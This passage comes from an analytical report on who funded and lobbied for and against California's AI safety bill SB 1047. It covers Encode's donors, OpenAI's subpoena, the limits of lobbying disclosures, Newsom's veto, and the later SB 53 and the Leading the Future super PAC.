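Encode says it has a "strict policy" against funding from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. It accepts money from those companies' ordinary employees and reports donations from staff at all of them. The statement is undated, so it may have been written after the SB 1047 campaign.

No known grant directly breaks this rule, but the rule does not bar indirect business money. Pinterest was backing the Youth Power Fund when the fund renewed Encode's grant in 2025, though it was not among the backers listed in 2023. The rule also does not cover investors in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying* reports that Omidyar Network and two other foundations bought nearly 50,000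 Anthropic shares in 2024. These holdings are a poor explanation for Encode Justice's support of SB 1047, since Anthropic wanted the bill cut back, but they do make the group less separate from the industry than the rule suggests.

### The donors' politics

Conservative critics have mostly questioned whether Encode is as nonpartisan as it claims. The Washington Examiner described its funders as left-of-centre, pointing to Omidyar and to Liz Simons and Mark Heising, the Democratic donors behind the Heising-Simons Foundation. It also listed staff who had worked for Democrats, including a California policy lead who had worked for Wiener. The Examiner was responding to Encode's support for an AI bill in Utah, and its *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) extended the criticism to Nebraska and Tennessee.

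Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with anyone who shares its goals. He cited its work with Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against non-consensual sexual deepfakes. This is a fair answer about whom Encode works with, but in it he did not dispute who the donors are. He did not need to, because the donation rule does not cover a donor's politics.

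The Examiner's description of the donors is accurate but omits Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, who account for the largest published grants and whose main concern is the danger of AI. In 2025 nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation for Encode came from the Freedom Track, and none came from the Fairness Track, which covers discrimination and inclusion. The fund denies that either track represents a side in party politics, but this split is still odd for a group that supposedly appeals to the left.

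Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, made a more serious criticism when he told Pluribus News that Omidyar Network's strategy was to fund several nonprofits that "create kind of an echo chamber". The criticism has some merit. Omidyar Network also funded Economic Security Project Action, whose California affiliate was the third sponsor of SB 1047. Tallinn's 2024 round recommended $142,000 for AIPI, which published polls favourable to the bill. That funding is another reason to trust AIPI's joint poll with Dean Ball more than the polls it ran alone.

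Shared donors account for only part of the coalition. SEIU and SAG-AFTRA distrusted technology companies without a foundation's encouragement. Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network said the network's money was "tiny drops in the bucket" compared with what the industry can spend.

### OpenAI's subpoena

In August 2025 OpenAI served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel. Encode received one too. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, Goldman (2025) reports that OpenAI appeared to suspect Elon Musk and other wealthy competitors of funding its critics. Musk was suing OpenAI for departing from its original nonprofit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Because Musk ran a rival AI company, xAI, a donation from him would have broken Encode's own rule on donations.

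The subpoena asked for documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, according to a San Francisco Standard passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. It also asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said that Encode had supported Musk and had not "fully disclosed" its funding, which raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors.

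Kwon was right that Encode's disclosure is incomplete. The group lists its funders without amounts and omits Omidyar Network, once its main funder. But OpenAI had little evidence for the suspicion about Musk, which The Decoder calls unsubstantiated. The closest link is the $10 million Musk gave to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, nine years before the grant programme that included Encode. The idea that he helped to found the group is even less plausible, because Revanur started it at 15 to fight a bail algorithm.

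The request about SB 53 also went well beyond who paid Encode. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that a judge had allowed OpenAI to seek some evidence in the case but was reconsidering after seeing how much it wanted.

Encode formally replied that it was not funded by Musk and so would not hand over any documents. In October 2025 Calvin said OpenAI had not responded. The denial rested on Encode's word, though no published grant contradicts it.

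## Spending for and against the bill

Nobody has published a total for either side's spending on SB 1047, and the disclosures California requires do not include the figures needed to calculate one. They do show who lobbied on the bill and, in some cases, the most an organization could have paid a lobbying firm to work on it.

### What a lobbying report counts

Organisations that hire lobbyists in California file a report with the Secretary of State every quarter. They list the bills they lobbied on and their total spending, but they do not have to divide the total among the bills (CalMatters, 2024).

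The total includes direct lobbying, which is paid contact with legislators or officials. It can also include advertising and payments to other groups for coalition building or grassroots campaigns, which can cost far more. Campaign donations appear in separate filings. An unpaid phone call from a donor to the governor may leave no record. Neither side has said what its polls on SB 1047 cost.

California does not require lobbyists to disclose which offices they visited, or employers to disclose which lobbyist worked on which bill. Some of the roughly $540 million reported statewide for 2024 is also counted twice, according to LAist's *Special interests poured more than half a billion dollars into California lobbying* (2025), because when a company pays a trade association to lobby, the company reports the payment and the association reports spending it.

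Even the lists of bills show only roughly what lobbyists did. California Target Book's *SB 1327* (2024) reproduces the filings that mention a journalism bill from the same session, and many of those filings also name SB 1047. Ballard Partners, one of Amazon's lobbying firms, listed SB 1047 for October to December 2024, after the veto, in exactly the same words as the previous quarter. The advocacy group TechEquity Collaborative was still listing the bill in early 2025, according to California Target Book's *SB 892* (2024). The entries also don't give the filer's position on a bill.

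### What the sponsors spent

Encode Justice's spending on SB 1047 is unknown. Coverage of the bill includes no 2024 lobbying figures from the tax returns of the group, its fiscal sponsor or the bill's two other sponsors. It also includes none of their California lobbying reports for that year, though the state's database may hold some. A tax-return figure would cover a full year of lobbying at every level of government, not just work on SB 1047. The group's grants don't show what it spent on the bill either, because some arrived after the veto and it could spend the money on other work.

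Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 across three filings for lobbying Congress. That figure does not show how much the group spent lobbying in Sacramento.

Some supporters of the bill had large lobbying budgets. The union SEIU reported spending nearly $3.4 million on lobbying in California in 2024, more than any other labour group. But SEIU took positions on hundreds of bills that session, and there is no sign that SB 1047 was among its priorities. Counting its whole lobbying budget as spending for the bill would greatly overstate the amount, as would counting a technology company's whole budget as spending against it.

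### Google's $10.7 million

Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the most any organisation had reported for one quarter in a decade. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) also gives this figure. LAist's article on the annual totals links the spending to Google's fight against "a media bill and AI regulations" and says the company won on both, so a reader could easily conclude that much of the money went on SB 1047.

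LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) reports that two associations received most of this money from Google: the California Taxpayers Association got $2.75 million, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association got $7 million. Nearly all of it went towards fighting other bills. The two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and advertised on television and social media against AB 886 and SB 1327, which would have made large platforms help pay for journalism. The taxpayers' group did not list SB 1047 in its report for the quarter. The industry association listed it among 25 bills, so a little of Google's money may have gone towards lobbying on SB 1047.

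Subtracting the two payments leaves about $950,000, which Google spent on more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies. There is no reason to think Google split the money evenly, at roughly $30,000 a bill, and the journalism bills alone could have accounted for much of it. Senator Steve Glazer estimated that his journalism bill would raise $500 million a year from the major platforms.

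The remainder was still more than three times Google's average quarterly spending earlier that year, and SB 1047 may explain part of the increase. The $950,000 is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on what Google reported spending against the bill that quarter, and the true figure was probably much lower.

Google's whole effort could have been larger than this. Wiener called the company a leading voice against SB 1047 but said its activity in the Capitol was "not a tidal wave" and was "much more online and on social media". His remark carries some weight because he had no obvious reason to play down an opponent's lobbying. Google can also work through groups it funds. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) describes the company paying the California Chamber of Commerce, among others, to influence legislators on its behalf. The article concerns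 a later privacy bill, but the Chamber was also one of the most active opponents of SB 1047.

### What other companies and associations reported

The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) puts combined lobbying spending by Google and Facebook, which Meta owns, at nearly $800,000 for the first half of 2024. That total covered SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Google averaged about $261,000 a quarter, which leaves roughly $275,000 for Meta over the six months.

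The filings for July to September give more detail. The table includes Amazon and IBM because they lobbied on SB 1047, but their filings do not show which side they took.

| Employer | Amount, July–September 2024 | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $950,000, excluding the two associations | More than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies | LAist |
| Meta | Nearly $366,000 in total | 30 bills and a set of privacy regulations | LAist; California Target Book |
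| Amazon | About $215,000 to four lobbying firms | Between 6 and 19 bills for each firm, and some other matters | California Target Book; California Target Book |
| Chamber of Progress | $45,000 to one firm | 10 bills | California Target Book |
| IBM | $28,000 to one firm | Three bills in the Legislature; SB 1047 alone with the governor's office | California Target Book |
| California Chamber of Commerce | $15,000 to one firm | Five bills | California Target Book |

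IBM's filing gives the closest estimate of what lobbying on SB 1047 cost. IBM's lobbying firm worked on only two other bills for the company that quarter, so its work on SB 1047 cost at most $28,000. The table is incomplete because California Target Book's two pages show only filings that also named one of two other bills. Still, the fees suggest that direct lobbying on one bill cost a company tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, well below the millions reported in headlines.

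Government Technology's *How Big Tech Won Big Against Regulation in California This Year* gives a much larger figure, $57 million in California lobbying by the internet industry in 2024, and compares it with nearly $200 million from the pharmaceutical and health lobby. These are probably national figures, because $200 million would be almost half of all lobbying spending reported to the state in the first nine months of the year.

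### OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator

Three of the best-known opponents have no published spending figure. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in spring 2024, according to KQED. It also lobbied against a bill on discrimination by AI systems and for one on labelling AI-generated content, so its full lobbying fee would cover more than SB 1047.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ran the most conspicuous campaign. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, urged voters to oppose the bill and encouraged senior politicians to criticise it. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names the adviser as Jason Kinney. He co-founded the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors, according to Capitol Weekly. Meta paid Axiom $48,000 that summer for work on seven bills, including SB 1047, so two of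 the bill's main opponents apparently used the same lobbying firm.

Much of the opposition cost very little. Y Combinator, which invests in and trains startups, circulated a letter in which more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* traces this to a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, which is a very different offence. Lovely also traces the spread of a claim that the shutdown duty would ruin open-source AI. Andreessen Horowitz made the claim, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li repeated it in *Fortune*, Nancy Pelosi cited Li in her statement against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. Lovely does not prove that Li got the idea from Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in her company. But the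 later citations are on the record, and they would not appear in a lobbying report.

The trade associations mostly wrote letters. Ten of them, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, sent a joint letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee on 8 May, which the software industry association SIIA (2024) published. The technology group NetChoice published a joint request for a veto in August, and the venture capital association NVCA (2024) sent its own request in September.

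### Whether money decided the veto

Several supporters of the bill thought the tech industry had secured the veto through money or intimidation. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign". Astral Codex Ten named Ron Conway, an investor and long-standing ally of Newsom, as a suspected influence.

Conway certainly gave money to Newsom's side. Astral Codex Ten puts his donation to the 2021 campaign against recalling the governor at $200,000, and the Los Angeles Times lists him among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000. He also opposed SB 1047, though the evidence for this is weaker. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (meetrajeshwar, 2024), a blog repost of a news report, names him among the influential figures who fought the bill.

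It is much less certain what Conway did about the bill. Astral Codex Ten writes that he "apparently lobbied" against it. Transformer says he "reportedly" lobbied hard and "seemingly" threatened Wiener's career, but cites no source for either claim. The idea that Newsom vetoed the bill to repay a favour is conjecture. Astral Codex Ten says only that it is plausible that Conway tops the list of people Newsom owes favours, and says it doesn't understand why he cared about SB 1047.

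Conway gave three years before the bill existed, as did the internet industry, which Government Technology reports gave $326,000 to Newsom's re-election campaign in 2021. These gifts may have bought goodwill, but the donors could not have been trying to stop SB 1047. On 13 September 2024, when the Legislature had already voted and the bill was on Newsom's desk, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. None of that money went to Newsom.

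Newsom provided better evidence that personal access mattered. Days before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". He was speaking at the annual conference of Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to his eldest child. He had also just listened backstage to two AI leaders arguing opposite sides, so the bill's supporters were not shut out. But some of its opponents had known him for decades, compared with months for its supporters. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the industry's lobbyists had been building relationships for five, ten or fifteen years. Astral Codex Ten likewise blamed the defeat on its side's late start. This explanation is more convincing than repaid favours because it doesn't require a secret bargain.

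Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that had little to do with lobbying. In May, before the heaviest spending, he warned that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it overregulated AI. The state had a $27.6 billion deficit, and technology companies and the businesses they support paid $56 billion in state taxes in 2022, according to the California Chamber of Commerce. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress predicted the veto on these grounds, telling Pluribus News that Newsom saw the industry as the economy's "crown jewel". Both groups opposed the bill, but Newsom's record fits their account. He twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks, despite pressure from the Teamsters union. Academics quoted by Government Technology said he would also need the industry's support if he ran for president, an explanation that again involves donors.

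Newsom did not always side with the industry, though. In the same season, he signed a law limiting addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

The industry may also have influenced Newsom by letter. In their letter of 8 May, the associations argued that a model's size is a poor measure of its risk, since smaller models can be more dangerous, and that the state should regulate high-risk uses instead of the technology. They copied the letter to Newsom's legislative office, and he made both points in his veto message nearly five months later. He may have reached the same view independently, but if he took it from the industry, a letter was enough to persuade him. The letter also shows that Astral Codex Ten was wrong to say that nobody had objected to the bill's neglect of small models, though the associations weren't asking for a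 stricter law.

The Legislature faced the same companies and many of the same donors as Governor Gavin Newsom, but it passed the bill comfortably. Opponents then had only Newsom left to persuade, and he vetoed it. CalMatters' calculation that corporate lobbying succeeds about 60% of the time is not useful here, because it ignores vetoes and would count SB 1047 as a defeat for the industry.

Money probably helped the opponents by paying for lobbyists Newsom trusted and by keeping donors close to him over many years. There is no evidence that a particular payment changed his decision, and he had his own reasons to veto the bill.

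### SB 53 a year later

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, including Li, to propose a policy for the most advanced models. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the successor bill, SB 53, to the veto and this group. Wiener was again the author and Encode again a co-sponsor. The Senate passed the bill 37–0, and Newsom signed it into law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

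Revanur argues that the failure of SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. She says the first campaign built a coalition, introduced legislators to the subject and established a working relationship with Wiener's office. It also made the issue prominent enough for Newsom to convene his experts, whose recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53. She has an interest in this account, since it presents a defeat as useful to later work. But the link through the expert group is well documented, and she concedes that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". Legislators had become more worried about AI after the release of models that reason through problems step by step, and SB 53 was less demanding than SB 1047, with no outside audits or shutdown requirement.

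Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, even though he still had wealthy friends in the industry and Revanur says OpenAI was lobbying against the bill behind the scenes. His signature is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about money. Astral Codex Ten had mocked the idea that he would ever produce better regulation, a suspicion that now looks too strong. Transformer's doubt that he would get anything more expansive than SB 1047 was closer to the outcome.

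But SB 53 cannot show what Newsom would have done with a narrower bill in 2024. The bill, the public mood and the models had all changed, and the industry had less reason to fight a law that mainly required disclosure. Industry pressure may well have defeated SB 1047, and the weaker SB 53 may well have passed because it provoked less opposition.

### Leading the Future

The industry's spending on AI politics has since become much larger and easier to see. Leading the Future, launched in 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money to influence elections but cannot give it to candidates. It supports candidates of both parties who oppose strict AI regulation. In the 2026 interview with Revanur, 80,000 Hours put the super PAC's fundraising for that year's midterm elections at $125 million. Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen* reports that Andreessen Horowitz donated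 $50 million and Andreessen personally donated another $25 million.

None of this measures spending in 2024. Leading the Future did not exist then, and it spends on elections across the country. Andreessen Horowitz's donations to it show that the firm came to consider AI regulation worth tens of millions of dollars, but the veto or the state bills that followed it may be part of the reason. In Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, similarly saw the millions that technology companies were spending on lobbying as a sign that legislators had become better at regulating them.

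Revanur thinks the super PAC looks "more and more like a paper tiger". The PAC spent against Alex Bores, an author of New York's AI safety law, and Revanur says some of its targets have gained name recognition and donations as a result. New York's law also passed despite a lobbying campaign backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which Bloomberg Law describes in *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

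In her view, political money works when it amplifies what the public already wants, or when hardly anyone is paying attention. By that test, SB 1047 was more vulnerable than its poll numbers suggested, because its support was shallow. Newsom could veto it with little fear of losing its supporters' votes, regardless of how much the industry had spent.
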